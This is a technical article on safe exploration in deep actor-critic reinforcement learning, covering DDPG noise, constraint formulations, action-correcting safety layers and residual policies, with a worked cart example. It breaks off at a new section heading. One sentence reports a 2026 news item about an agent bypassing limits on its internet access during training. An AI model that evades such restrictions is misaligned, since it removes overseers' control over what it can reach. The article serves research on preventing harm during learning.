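# Safe exploration in deep actor-critic reinforcement learning: safe starting policies and limits on exploration noise

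## What safe exploration asks of an actor-critic learner

Safe exploration is the problem of how a machine can learn by trial and error without doing harm. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) chooses actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. To find a better policy, the agent has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and outside a simulator some of those actions cause damage. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the example of an industrial arm that learns to assemble a new product in a factory and may damage itself or the plant, or injure people working nearby. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration among five practical research problems about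 accidents in machine learning.

Actor-critic methods train two neural networks, an actor that picks the action and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from it. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced a much-studied example, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), for tasks where the action is a continuous quantity such as a force. A designer can try to protect such a learner in two simple ways, by starting training from a policy that already satisfies the constraints (safe initialisation) and by putting a hard bound on how far exploration strays from what the policy would otherwise do (a noise limit).

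"Safe" can refer to the policy at the start of training, to every policy used during training, or to the final policy. A safe starting policy can become dangerous after a few updates, and training can still produce a safe final policy after a disastrous run. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, distinguish safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general by its requirement that every intermediate policy be safe as well as the final one.

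Harm during training became a practical concern for language-model agents in 2026. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent bypassed the limits on its internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The experiments on safe starting policies and noise limits for DDPG and related algorithms instead involve control tasks, where the action is a force, a torque or a steering angle.

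### A cart between two walls

As an example, a cart of mass 1 moves along a straight track with walls at positions −1 and +1. The state *s* is the cart's position *x* and velocity *v*. The action *a* is a force between −1 and 1, and the task is to bring the cart to rest at 0. Lillicrap and colleagues' tasks include a version without walls, in which a mass starts each trial at a random position with a random velocity.

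The reward might be −*x*² at each step, which is highest when the cart is at the centre. A separate cost signal is 1 for each step in which the cart touches a wall and 0 otherwise. The actor, written μ(*s*), maps the state to a force. The critic, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the sum of future rewards if the cart receives force *a* now and the actor's forces from then on. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

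The actor learns from the critic's slope, which shows whether a slightly stronger push to the right would raise or lower the predicted reward. The learner can compute this slope because the critic is a smooth function of the force.

This reward includes no penalty for hitting walls, so a policy that bounces off a wall on its way to the centre may score nearly as well as one that brakes in time. Some methods therefore train a second critic on the cost, to estimate future wall contact as the first critic estimates future reward. The original DDPG has only the reward critic. When Lillicrap and colleagues applied it to a racing game, they gave collisions a reward of −1, so the algorithm did not track collisions separately from the rest of the reward.

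### The DDPG loop

At each time step DDPG does the following:

1. The actor computes μ(*s*), the algorithm adds a random number to it, and the cart receives the force *a* = μ(*s*) + noise.
2. The environment returns a reward *r* and a next state *s′*. The algorithm stores the transition (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*) in a replay buffer, which holds the latest million transitions.
3. The algorithm draws a random batch of stored transitions (64 in the low-dimensional tasks) and computes a target for each:

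$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \mu'(s'))$$

4. It changes the critic's weights so as to shrink the mean squared difference between *Q*(*s*, *a*) and *y*.
5. It changes the actor's weights θ in the direction that raises the critic's estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_a Q(s_i,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s_i)}\; \nabla_\theta\, \mu(s_i)$$

*Q′* and μ′ are slow copies of the critic and the actor, called target networks. After every update, they move a thousandth of the way towards the current networks. Without them, the critic would fit a target that shifts with its own updates, and its estimates would tend to diverge. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning was very poor in many environments without target networks.

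The actor's update formula applies the chain rule. Suppose the cart is at *x* = 0.8, drifting right, the actor outputs a further push of 0.2 to the right, and the critic's slope there is −3, so that more force to the right means less predicted reward. The factor ∇ₐ*Q* is that −3, the factor ∇μ measures how the force depends on each weight, and the update changes the weights so that the force in this state falls. The algorithm never checks whether the new force is acceptable. The update's direction is only as reliable as the critic's slope, which comes from a fitted estimate. Lillicrap and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the actual returns and found them accurate in simple tasks such as a pendulum and worse in harder ones, although the actors still learned competent behaviour.

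The actor changes after every step, even within an episode (one trial from start to reset). Training took up to 2.5 million steps on nearly all the problems in the DDPG experiments, so a claim that "every policy during training" was safe would cover up to 2.5 million slightly different actors, each with exploration noise added.

### The noise and the near-zero start

For the noise Lillicrap and colleagues used an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull back towards zero. With their settings (θ = 0.15, σ = 0.2) and a time step of one, it reads

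$$n_{t+1} = 0.85\, n_t + 0.2\, \varepsilon_t$$

where ε is a fresh standard normal draw. Its standard deviation settles at about 0.38, more than a third of the cart's full force. Successive values resemble each other, and this was the purpose: a heavy object with momentum hardly moves if each shove cancels the last one. Near a wall the same property is unwelcome. Over a long stretch these correlated shoves add up to a net push about three and a half times as large as independent shoves of the same size would give. Amodei and colleagues warned in general terms that exploration which follows a coherent course over time could do more harm than scattered random actions. They had cleverer strategies than this in mind, but the arithmetic for the cart points the same way.

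CleanRL, a public library of reinforcement learning code, replaces the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with independent Gaussian noise at a setting of 0.1. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022), in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name Gaussian and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise as the two most prominent types, and observe that practitioners typically choose a scale and keep it constant throughout training. With a constant scale, the noise pushes the cart as hard in the last training episode as in the first. Neither type of noise has an upper bound. The actor's last layer (a tanh function) keeps its own output within range, but the algorithm adds the noise afterwards. Clipping the sum to the motor's range limits the force to what the motor can deliver, but a force within that range can still be unsafe.

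Test results can also hide safety failures during training. Lillicrap and colleagues evaluated their policies at intervals by running them without exploration noise. This is a fair test of what the actor has learned, but the training data came from the actor with noise added. A cart could avoid the walls in every test run and still hit them throughout training. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced OpenAI's *Safety Gym* benchmark, therefore recommends a measure that covers all of the agent's experience, and proposes the average cost over the whole of training.

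DDPG's default starting policy is also unsafe, though it can look cautious. Lillicrap and colleagues drew the weights of the final layers from a very narrow range (±0.003 for low-dimensional inputs, ±0.0003 for images), so that the actor and the critic both start with outputs near zero. For the cart, this means almost no force in any state and no strong preference for left or right. With zero force, a cart at *x* = 0.5 moving right at speed 0.8 coasts the remaining 0.5 and hits the wall. Full braking would stop it within *v*²/2 = 0.32, so a safe policy exists from this state, but the near-zero actor doesn't follow it. Also, when the actor's output is close to zero, nearly all the force on the cart is noise.

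In discussing side effects, Amodei and colleagues note that a robot that suddenly stops acting may be "anything but passive" if it was carrying a heavy box. They suggest replacing the do-nothing baseline with a policy known to be safe but suboptimal, and improving from there. For the cart, this policy could be a few lines of conventional control code that brakes whenever the stopping distance *v*²/2 comes close to the remaining gap.

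### Off-policy learning, and where the violations happen

Although DDPG is an off-policy method, it still has to take risks because it gathers its own data, using its current actor plus noise. Only the updates are off-policy, since a batch from the buffer may contain transitions that a much earlier actor produced. DDPG can learn from these transitions because the target *y* needs only their reward and next state, which depend on the environment and the action taken, regardless of why it was taken. The current target actor then supplies the next action.

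On-policy methods learn only from data the current policy has just produced, and then discard it. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), proximal policy optimization (PPO) and constrained policy optimization (CPO) all work this way.

Safety violations happen when the cart moves, which is in step 1 of the loop and its counterpart in the on-policy methods. Replaying the record of a crash does not crash the cart again. The two kinds of method differ in how much movement they need. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for safe autonomous driving, reports that an earlier code base needed tens of millions of interactions and attributes this to its on-policy algorithms, which include CPO. The DDPG experiments mostly stayed under 2.5 million steps. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but at one wall contact per thousand steps, 2.5 million steps would mean 2,500 contacts and 25 million would mean 25,000.

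The replay buffer also accepts transitions from any source, so a designer can fill it with the records of a trusted controller or a human operator before the learner takes any action. Offline reinforcement learning takes this further and trains only on a fixed set of data. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such training poses essentially no risk, since the agent never interacts with the real environment. Deploying the trained agent still carries risk.

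### What counts as a violation

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps reward and cost apart. The learner looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

where *c* is the cost and *d* the safety budget. Ray and colleagues prefer this to subtracting a penalty from the reward because nobody can calculate in advance which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. They also concede a standing criticism: the designer still has to write the cost function correctly. A cost that counts wall contacts is blind to somebody's hand on the track.

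An expected-cost budget of this kind is an average over episodes, and it permits things that a reader might not call safe. Other formulations are stricter. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any violation at all. A per-state constraint has to hold at every single step, in its strongest form with probability 1. Three imaginary cart policies show how far these can disagree (costs undiscounted):

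| Behaviour of the cart | Expected contact steps per episode | Episodes with contact | Budget of 1 expected step | Chance limit of 2% | No contact at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushes a wall for one step in every episode | 1 | 100% | met | broken | broken |
| Sticks to a wall for 100 steps in one episode out of 100 | 1 | 1% | met | met | broken |
| Brushes a wall for one step in 3 episodes out of 100 | 0.03 | 3% | met | broken | broken |

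Discounting loosens the budget further. With DDPG's γ of 0.99, a contact at step 300 adds only about 0.05 to the total, so a policy can hit the wall late in the episode with almost no effect on that total.

The probability of at least one contact can never exceed the expected number of contact steps, so a designer who keeps the expected number at or below 0.02 also keeps the probability at or below 2%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into the cost function. For an episode of *T* + 1 steps and a permitted probability δ, each unsafe state has a cost of 1 − δ/(*T* + 1) and each safe state has a cost of −δ/(*T* + 1). The total over an episode with *N* unsafe steps is *N* − δ. Requiring the expected total to be at most zero therefore limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ, which also limits the probability of any unsafe step to δ. With discounting,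 the guarantee holds only approximately unless the designer tightens the constant. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The cart that sticks to the wall in one episode out of 100 meets the 2% limit on the probability of contact but would fail this cost constraint.

Constraints that must hold with probability 1 restrict exploration noise the most. However good the actor, raw Gaussian noise has some probability, perhaps tiny, of producing full force towards the wall for enough steps in a row to reach it. So no cart that explores with unlimited Gaussian noise can satisfy "no contact, with probability 1", unless something else intervenes. A hard limit on the noise removes this particular obstacle. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers such constraints, which must hold even during training, including a cap on the total cost of each episode. Wachi and colleagues show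 how to turn this cap into a limit for each step by tracking the cost so far. If the cart may touch the walls for three steps in an episode and has used two, its limit from then on is one.

Wachi and colleagues note that formulations whose safety constraints must hold with probability 1 usually achieve greater safety but lower reward.

All these formulas define which policies are acceptable, but not when the learner must have one. Ray and colleagues state that the constrained decision process does not by itself provide a way to explore within the constraints. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, require the policy in every training episode *n* to keep its expected cost within the budget *d*. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires safety at every time step during learning. The per-episode rule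 is much weaker. With a budget of one contact step per episode, a cart could hit the wall about a thousand times over a thousand training episodes, and each of its policies would still satisfy the rule. Wachi and colleagues find that, among the algorithms they survey, those that aim at safety after convergence mostly use cumulative costs, while those that try to guarantee it during training mostly use per-step constraints.

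A learner that knows nothing cannot satisfy any version of safe exploration from the first step. Yang and colleagues explain that, without any model of the environment, it can only find out which transitions are unsafe by making them. It therefore needs some knowledge from outside, either a rough model of the dynamics or a policy that somebody already trusts.

### Six routes from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* surveyed the possible sources of that knowledge before most of the deep-learning experiments existed. Its account of the danger begins with ordinary exploration rules such as epsilon-greedy, which occasionally picks a random action, and R-max, which treats every untried action as promising. Neither rule is designed to avoid catastrophes. This is harmless in a video game, where the worst outcome is a lost score, but serious for a helicopter that could crash.

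Engineers often deal with this by writing rules by hand. Amodei and colleagues describe a helicopter whose program overrides the learned policy and gains altitude whenever it gets too close to the ground. They accept that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. The cart is such a case because one rule covers both walls, but nobody can write down every way a power grid controller might fail.

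They then describe six approaches that research had taken or might take. Risk-sensitive criteria change the objective, for instance from average to worst-case performance. Expert demonstrations reduce the need to explore. Simulated exploration moves the dangerous part of learning into a simulator, though some real-world exploration will probably remain. Bounded exploration lets the agent act freely inside a region of states where even the worst action is recoverable. Trusted policy oversight allows only actions from which a trusted policy could recover. Later methods with a fallback policy develop this idea. Human oversight refers risky actions to a person, who may be too slow to review so many decisions.

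In their passage on demonstrations, Amodei and colleagues briefly propose combining a safe start with a noise limit. The designer could use demonstrations to create a baseline policy and, if further learning is necessary, limit the size of any exploration away from it. They ran no experiment on this proposal, and they did not say how large a departure would be acceptable or how one would know that the baseline itself was safe.

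The proposal about demonstrations limits how far the force may differ from the baseline's force, wherever the cart is. Bounded exploration instead allows any force as long as the cart stays near the centre and moves slowly enough to stop. That requires knowing which states are safe and having a backup ready to take over at the edge. The proposal about demonstrations needs no map of the safe region, but it depends heavily on the baseline.

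The cart example shows how heavily the safety of a noise limit depends on the baseline policy. The cart starts at rest in the centre, and the noise limit is 0.1, a tenth of the full force. If the baseline is the near-zero actor, a steady push of 0.1 meets no resistance and carries the cart into a wall after about four and a half time units. If the baseline instead pushes back with a force of half the displacement, plus enough damping to prevent overshoot, the same push moves the cart to 0.2 and holds it there. No other sequence of pushes within the limit moves it further, because this baseline corrects the error before it accumulates.

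## Learning from a random start: reward penalties and an action-correcting layer in DDPG

A designer without a trusted baseline has to start DDPG from an actor whose outputs are near zero. The usual precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something dangerous. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) compared this with a safety layer, a short calculation that changes the actor's chosen action if a learned model predicts that it would break a limit. Their goal was zero constraint violations throughout learning, including under the first policy.

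### Why a penalty comes too late

A reward penalty cannot prevent the cart's first collision. Suppose the reward includes −1 for each step in contact with a wall. At first, DDPG's critic outputs values near zero, so it does not train the actor to brake. The critic can learn about the penalty only from transitions in the replay buffer, and none of them includes the penalty until the cart has hit a wall.

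The penalty probably won't prevent the next few collisions either. The first collision lowers the critic's estimate for the moment just before impact, when braking no longer helps. At speed 0.8 the cart needs 0.8 time units of full braking to stop, which is 16 steps if it acts every 0.05 time units. The critic has to lower its estimates for states that far back, but the penalty spreads backwards through the targets *y* roughly one step at a time, and the target networks slow it further. Dalal and colleagues argue more generally that an agent with a shaped reward has to break the constraints often enough for the negative effect to propagate.

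A designer can penalise the agent for entering a strip in front of each wall, so that it can learn from the penalty without a collision. This helps only if the agent can still turn back once inside the strip, and the designer has to choose the strip's width in advance.

### Penalties in the Ball and Spaceship tasks

Dalal and colleagues built four simulated tasks to test this. In the Ball tasks, the agent steers a ball towards a target that jumps to a new random place every two seconds. The ball moves along the interval from 0 to 1 (Ball-1D) or inside a unit cube (Ball-3D), and the action sets its velocity directly. The reward is 1 at the target and falls to zero at a distance of about 0.32. In the Spaceship tasks, the action is the thrust of two engines, so the ship has momentum, as the cart does. The ship must reach a fixed target between two parallel walls (Corridor) or inside a diamond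 of four walls (Arena). It earns 1,000 points on arrival and nothing before. In all four tasks, crossing the boundary ends the episode and counts as one violation.

They set the penalty to −1 in the Ball tasks and −1,000 in the Spaceship tasks, and tried strip widths of 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20 and 0.23. For each width they trained DDPG with 10 random seeds, ran an evaluation episode after every training episode, and counted the evaluation episodes that ended in a violation. At every width, a significant share of evaluation episodes still ended in a violation. The best width differed from task to task, and the counts showed no clear trend as the strip widened.

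The choice is awkward because of the tasks' dimensions. The corridor is 1 wide, so strips of 0.23 along both walls cover 46% of it. In the Ball tasks, the target can appear 0.2 from a wall, so with a strip of 0.23, a ball resting exactly on the target would receive both a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.

DDPG without penalties reached a reasonable return in Ball-1D, but in Ball-3D only the better seeds did. Penalties improved returns in both tasks. In the Spaceship tasks, DDPG failed to find a reasonable policy with or without penalties, and the penalised version ended with strongly negative returns. The original Spaceship reward is never negative, so those returns must include the penalties and don't show that the ship flew worse. The penalised version may have done poorly because a crash ends the episode, a possibility Dalal and colleagues do not examine. A ship deep inside the strip loses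 1,000 points for every step it spends flying out, and may lose less by hitting the wall at once.

With the safety layer, none of the 10 seeds in any of the four tasks produced a violation. The layer also gave the highest return in the Ball tasks and was the only method to converge in the Spaceship tasks. Dalal and colleagues say it sped up learning because rewards are sparse, and a ship that keeps crashing rarely stays in play long enough to find the target.

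### The smallest correction that keeps the signal within its limit

The layer works on a safety signal, a measured quantity *c̄*(*s*) that has to stay at or below a limit *C*, such as a temperature or a position. A linear model predicts the signal one step ahead:

$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

The vector *g*(*s*) describes how sensitive the signal is to each component of the action. Dalal and colleagues computed it with a neural network with one hidden layer of 10 units, which they fitted to recorded transitions by least squares. The predicted signal can depend on the state in a complicated way, but in any one state it is linear in the action.

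Given the actor's proposal μ(*s*), the layer looks for the closest action whose predicted signal respects the limit:

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\,\lVert a-\mu(s)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c(s)+g(s)^\top a\le C$$

If the proposal already meets the limit, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the closest permitted action lies exactly on the limit. To find it, one adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ and sets the derivative with respect to *a* to zero. This gives *a* − μ(*s*) + λ*g*(*s*) = 0, so the corrected action is

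$$a^* = \mu(s) - \lambda\, g(s)$$

Substituting this into *c̄*(*s*) + *g*(*s*)ᵀ*a* = *C* and solving for λ gives

$$\lambda = \left[\frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^\top\mu(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right]^+$$

where the superscript + replaces a negative value with zero. The numerator is the predicted overshoot.

If the signal is 0.85, the limit 0.9, the sensitivity 0.1 and the proposed action 1, the predicted signal is 0.85 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.95, which is 0.05 over the limit. The multiplier is 0.05/0.1² = 5, and the corrected action is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which brings the predicted signal to 0.9. If the action has a second component that does not affect the signal, the layer does not change it, so a ball can slide along a wall at full speed. For example, with sensitivities (0.1, 0), a proposal of (1, 0.7) becomes (0.5, 0.7).

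With several constraints, the layer computes a multiplier for each and applies only the largest. The result is exact as long as no more than one constraint needs a correction at a time, but in a corner two might. Dalal and colleagues saw no problems near corners in their tasks. Where constraints meet, they suggest treating the distance to the nearer of two walls as a single signal.

### What the zero-violation result covers

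The actor in these experiments starts out as random as in plain DDPG, so the first policy's safety comes entirely from the layer, which needs a trained model. For each task, Dalal and colleagues collected the model's training data by running 1,000 episodes of uniformly random actions, each ending at a time limit or a violation. They leave these episodes out of their violation counts. They argue that a real plant usually has a conservative controller that takes over when an alarm goes off, and that the alarm can go off well before real danger. This setup makes the data collection safe, but it requires a trusted policy of the kind that other methods start from.

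It is also hard to check the model before relying on it, because a low prediction error on recorded data doesn't show that the safety layer will keep the system safe. When Dalal and colleagues repeated one random action throughout each data-gathering episode, the model's predictions became more accurate, but the safety layer performed worse.

Dalal and colleagues claim zero violations during training, but their published counts come from the evaluation episodes. If they switched off exploration noise in these episodes, as Lillicrap and colleagues did, the counts don't measure how safe the actor and layer were with the noise used in training.

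The layer also uses a stricter limit than the one that defines a violation. The ball may move between 0 and 1, but the layer is designed to keep it between 0.1 and 0.9, a margin of 0.1 on each side. For the spaceship, the margin is 0.05.

Momentum makes this gap essential. The linear model predicts that the signal will not change when the action is zero. This is nearly right for the ball, whose velocity is the action, but a cart coasting at speed 0.8 keeps moving without any force, and the model has no term for that movement. The layer may not start to brake until the cart reaches the inner limit, and the cart then has to stop within the gap. With a gap of 0.05 and full braking, it can stop from speeds up to about 0.32 (where *v*²/2 = 0.05), so at 0.8 it hits the wall. Dalal and colleagues accept that inertia requires "reasonable slack", and their result suggests that 0.05 was enough for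 the speeds their ship reached, with damping in the simulation to slow it.

The two domains differ in what control engineers call *relative degree*. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (2024) defines this as the number of times you must differentiate the constrained quantity with respect to time before the control input appears. The ball's position has relative degree 1, since its first derivative is the action, while the cart's position has relative degree 2. When the relative degree is 2 or more, a controller has to remove the accumulated velocity before the system reaches the limit, so a correction that looks one step ahead can come too late.

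Later tests on other tasks were much less favourable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, combined the layer with TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. Across six tasks, unsafe steps made up between 4% and 39% of training with the layer, and between 6% and 63% without it. For a quadrotor following a circular path, the layer barely helped (39% against 42%). Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the linear approximation and the one-step horizon. Their cost signal also put the method at a disadvantage. It was 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so it did not change as the system neared the limit, whereas Dalal and colleagues designed the layer for smooth physical quantities.

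*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) tested the layer with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method whose actor outputs a probability distribution over actions. Even after pretraining on a million random steps, the layer did no better than the paper's own method on either reward or cost in a navigation task with obstacles. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of training an accurate cost model.

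Zhang and colleagues propose a layer that accounts for costs further into the future. It uses a second critic, trained to predict long-term cost, and adjusts the action in up to 20 small gradient steps to lower that prediction. They also train the actor itself to avoid cost. In a task where a four-legged robot has to stay below a speed limit, unsafe steps fell to 0.6% of training. When they kept the correction but trained the actor on reward alone, the figure was 13%. The correction evidently works better when the actor's proposed action is already close to safe.

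### Noise added after the correction

In the worked example, the corrected action of 0.5 puts the predicted signal at its limit. If the algorithm adds exploration noise after this correction, any positive draw pushes the predicted signal over the limit. A draw of 0.38, one standard deviation of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise described earlier, raises the action to 0.88 and the predicted signal to 0.938. Symmetric noise would break the limit in about half of the steps where the layer has corrected the action. If the algorithm instead adds the noise to the actor's proposal and then corrects the sum, the executed action stays within the predicted limit for any draw.

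Dalal and colleagues do not state whether they add the noise before or after the correction. They describe the layer as the last layer of the policy network and take their remaining settings from Lillicrap and colleagues, who add noise to the policy's output. Taken literally, this means the noise comes after the correction. It may still not have pushed the agent past the real boundary, since an overshoot of 0.038 is well within the gap of 0.1 between the inner limit and that boundary in the Ball tasks.

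Later algorithms differ on whether to add noise before or after correcting the action. Zhang and colleagues add it before. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) lists the noise after the projection in its algorithm. If the actor outputs a Gaussian distribution, the designer has to project both the mean and the standard deviation, according to *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), because a safe mean with a wide spread still produces unsafe actions. A designer could also allow noise only on the safe side of a boundary, though this would affect the gradient.

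### When no permitted action exists

The closed-form solution assumes that some action can satisfy the constraint. If the signal in the worked example has already reached 1.02, the formula gives an action of −1.2. If the motor can go no lower than −1, the problem has no solution.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues studied this with three agents that accelerate towards separate targets on a plane without colliding. Each agent restricts the others, so several constraints can be active at once, and two agents that approach each other fast enough cannot avoid a collision. They therefore replaced the closed form with a numerical solver and compared a hard version of the constraints with a soft one:

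$$\min_{a,\,\epsilon\ge 0}\ \lVert a-\mu(s)\rVert^2+\rho\sum_j \epsilon_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c_j(s)+g_j(s)^\top a\le C_j+\epsilon_j$$

Each ε is an amount by which the solver may exceed a limit, and ρ, set to 1,000 in the paper, penalizes this heavily. In the example above, the soft version would return −1 and exceed the limit by 0.02. The hard version has no solution, so the unsafe proposal may go through uncorrected.

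Under normal conditions, neither version had any collisions in training or testing. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues then made the tasks more difficult, either by starting the agents in unsafe positions or by disturbing them after every step. The hard problem became infeasible in 20.9% of episodes with unsafe starts and in 56.7% with disturbances. The table gives averages over 10 seeds, with 8,000 training episodes per run.

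| Condition | Safety layer | Collisions in training | Collisions in testing | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starts | none | 174,267 | 1,387 | −94 |
| Unsafe starts | hard | 27,210 | 137 | −84 |
| Unsafe starts | soft | 3,977 | 53 | −136 |
| Disturbances | none | 194,844 | 1,500 | −92 |
| Disturbances | hard | 112,190 | 678 | −90 |
| Disturbances | soft | 3,899 | 41 | −87 |

The soft version removed about 98% of the collisions in both cases, but it reduced the reward when the agents started in unsafe positions. It still left about one collision for every two training episodes. When a system can enter states from which no action is safe, a better solver only limits the damage, and preventing it requires acting several steps earlier.

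### Several proposals, one executed action

A correcting layer also affects what the actor learns. In the worked example, proposals of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 all become 0.5, so they lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) and show that its effect depends on where the designer puts the correction.

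The designer can put it inside the policy, as Dalal and colleagues do. The critic then sees only corrected actions, and the actor's update contains one more factor, the derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposal:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac1N\sum_i \nabla_{a}Q(s_i,a)\big|_{a=a^*(s_i)}\;\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial \mu}\;\nabla_\theta\,\mu(s_i)$$

For proposals above 0.5 in the example, that derivative is zero, so the actor receives no update from this state, however steep the critic's slope, and may keep proposing 1. When the action has several components, the derivative is the matrix *I* − *gg*ᵀ/(*g*ᵀ*g*), which removes any change in the direction of *g* and keeps the rest. The actor can still learn to move along the wall, but it gets no gradient for how hard to push against it.

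The designer can instead treat the correction as part of the environment. DDPG then runs unmodified, and its critic is trained on the proposed actions and the rewards that follow from the corrected ones. A perfect critic would give the proposals 0.6, 0.8 and 1 the same value, so its slope would be zero here too. Markgraf and colleagues argue that a real critic's errors can leave enough slope for the actor to keep learning. When the correction is part of the policy, the projection itself makes the slope zero, so critic errors cannot change it.

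They tested both arrangements on four tasks, with seven training runs each. All versions used projections onto safe sets computed from known dynamics, so the comparison concerns how well the agents learned. The table below gives the mean returns for TD3 (closer to zero is better). The last two columns show the best of the remedies and weights they tried.

| Task | In the environment | In the policy | In the environment, with remedy | In the policy, with remedy |
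|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the correction inside the policy did clearly worse in three of the four tasks, and several of those runs failed to converge. For A2C, the two arrangements give identical updates. Its critic estimates the value of a state regardless of the action, and its actor learns from the probability of the proposed action, so no gradient has to pass through the projection.

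The remedies again use a penalty, this time for needing a correction. In the environment version, Markgraf and colleagues subtract from the reward an amount proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In the policy version, they add that distance to the actor's loss or train a separate critic to predict future corrections. The agent can learn from this penalty while the layer keeps the system safe, whereas it can learn from a collision penalty only after a collision. The penalty's weight still matters, since the largest weight lowered the environment version's return on the pendulum from −11.5 to −45.5. With its remedy, the policy version always matched or beat the penalised environment version, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute, mostly because it has to differentiate through a general-purpose solver. The closed form of Dalal and colleagues avoids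 that extra computation.

Aliasing also affects how safe the final policy is if the layer is removed after training. The trained TD3 quadrotor policy in the environment version still needed 194 corrections on average, or 46 with the largest penalty, so these actors are safe only with the projection.

### Correcting only the movement towards a limit

ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") is a safety layer that accounts for the system's own drift, which the linear model of Dalal and colleagues leaves out. It gives each constraint *k*(*s*) ≤ 0 a slack variable that measures the remaining room, and converts the learner's action into a movement that keeps *k*(*s*) plus the slack at zero. As the room shrinks, the same action produces less movement towards the limit. One term cancels the drift at the limit, and another pushes the system back after a violation. The designer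 has to supply formulas for the constraints and equations for the dynamics, in which the control must enter linearly. For the cart, a suitable constraint would limit position plus stopping distance, so that the force affects it directly.

The original ATACOM weakened movements away from the limit as well as toward it, so a robot close to a boundary had difficulty leaving it. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* changes the method to weaken only movements toward the limit. At each step, the new version computes whether the sampled action would raise or lower each constraint value, and ignores the constraints that the action moves away from.

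The experiments used 15 seeds and ran entirely in simulation, on air hockey with robot arms and on a quadrotor that follows a moving target around an obstacle. They measured violations as the total amount by which the constraints were exceeded in an episode. SAC without constraints performed better on the quadrotor and on a planar arm controlled by acceleration, but its final policies still broke the constraints. SAC with the directional layer reached similar final performance with violations close to zero throughout training. In the hardest task, with a seven-joint KUKA arm, SAC learned nothing useful without the constraint information.

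Some violations remained, and they were more frequent in the first epochs than with the original ATACOM because the directional version restricts movement less. The method's guarantee assumes a perfect model, but the model for the KUKA task left out the arm's torques and its low-level controller, so the faster strokes may also have caused small violations.

An action-correcting layer also cannot undo a bad starting state. *CALOS* (2026) describes a quadrotor safety layer that limits roll and pitch to 60°. When the drone started on its path, one variant had no roll violations in any episode. When the drone started far from the path, which never happened in training, another variant exceeded the limit for up to three consecutive steps while the controller corrected the initial error.

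A version of ATACOM learns the constraints from data when nobody can write them down. It normally begins with a warm-up phase in which the robot moves without constraints, much like the random episodes of Dalal and colleagues. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that in air hockey with velocity control, where each action affects the constraint directly, the layer could learn the constraint itself instead of a long-term estimate of violations. With a fixed safety threshold and no warm-up data, this variant learned faster and broke the constraints less than the others, mainly because the robot moved unprotected for less time at the start.

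## Starting from a working controller: residual policy learning with DDPG

Many machines already have a controller that works most of the time, so a designer doesn't have to start with a random actor. In residual policy learning, the existing controller (the base policy) keeps running throughout training, and the actor learns only a correction to its actions. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) developed the method with DDPG for simulated robot arms. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same idea at about the same time and trained a real robot to assemble blocks, using a conventional feedback controller as the base.

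### Base action plus correction

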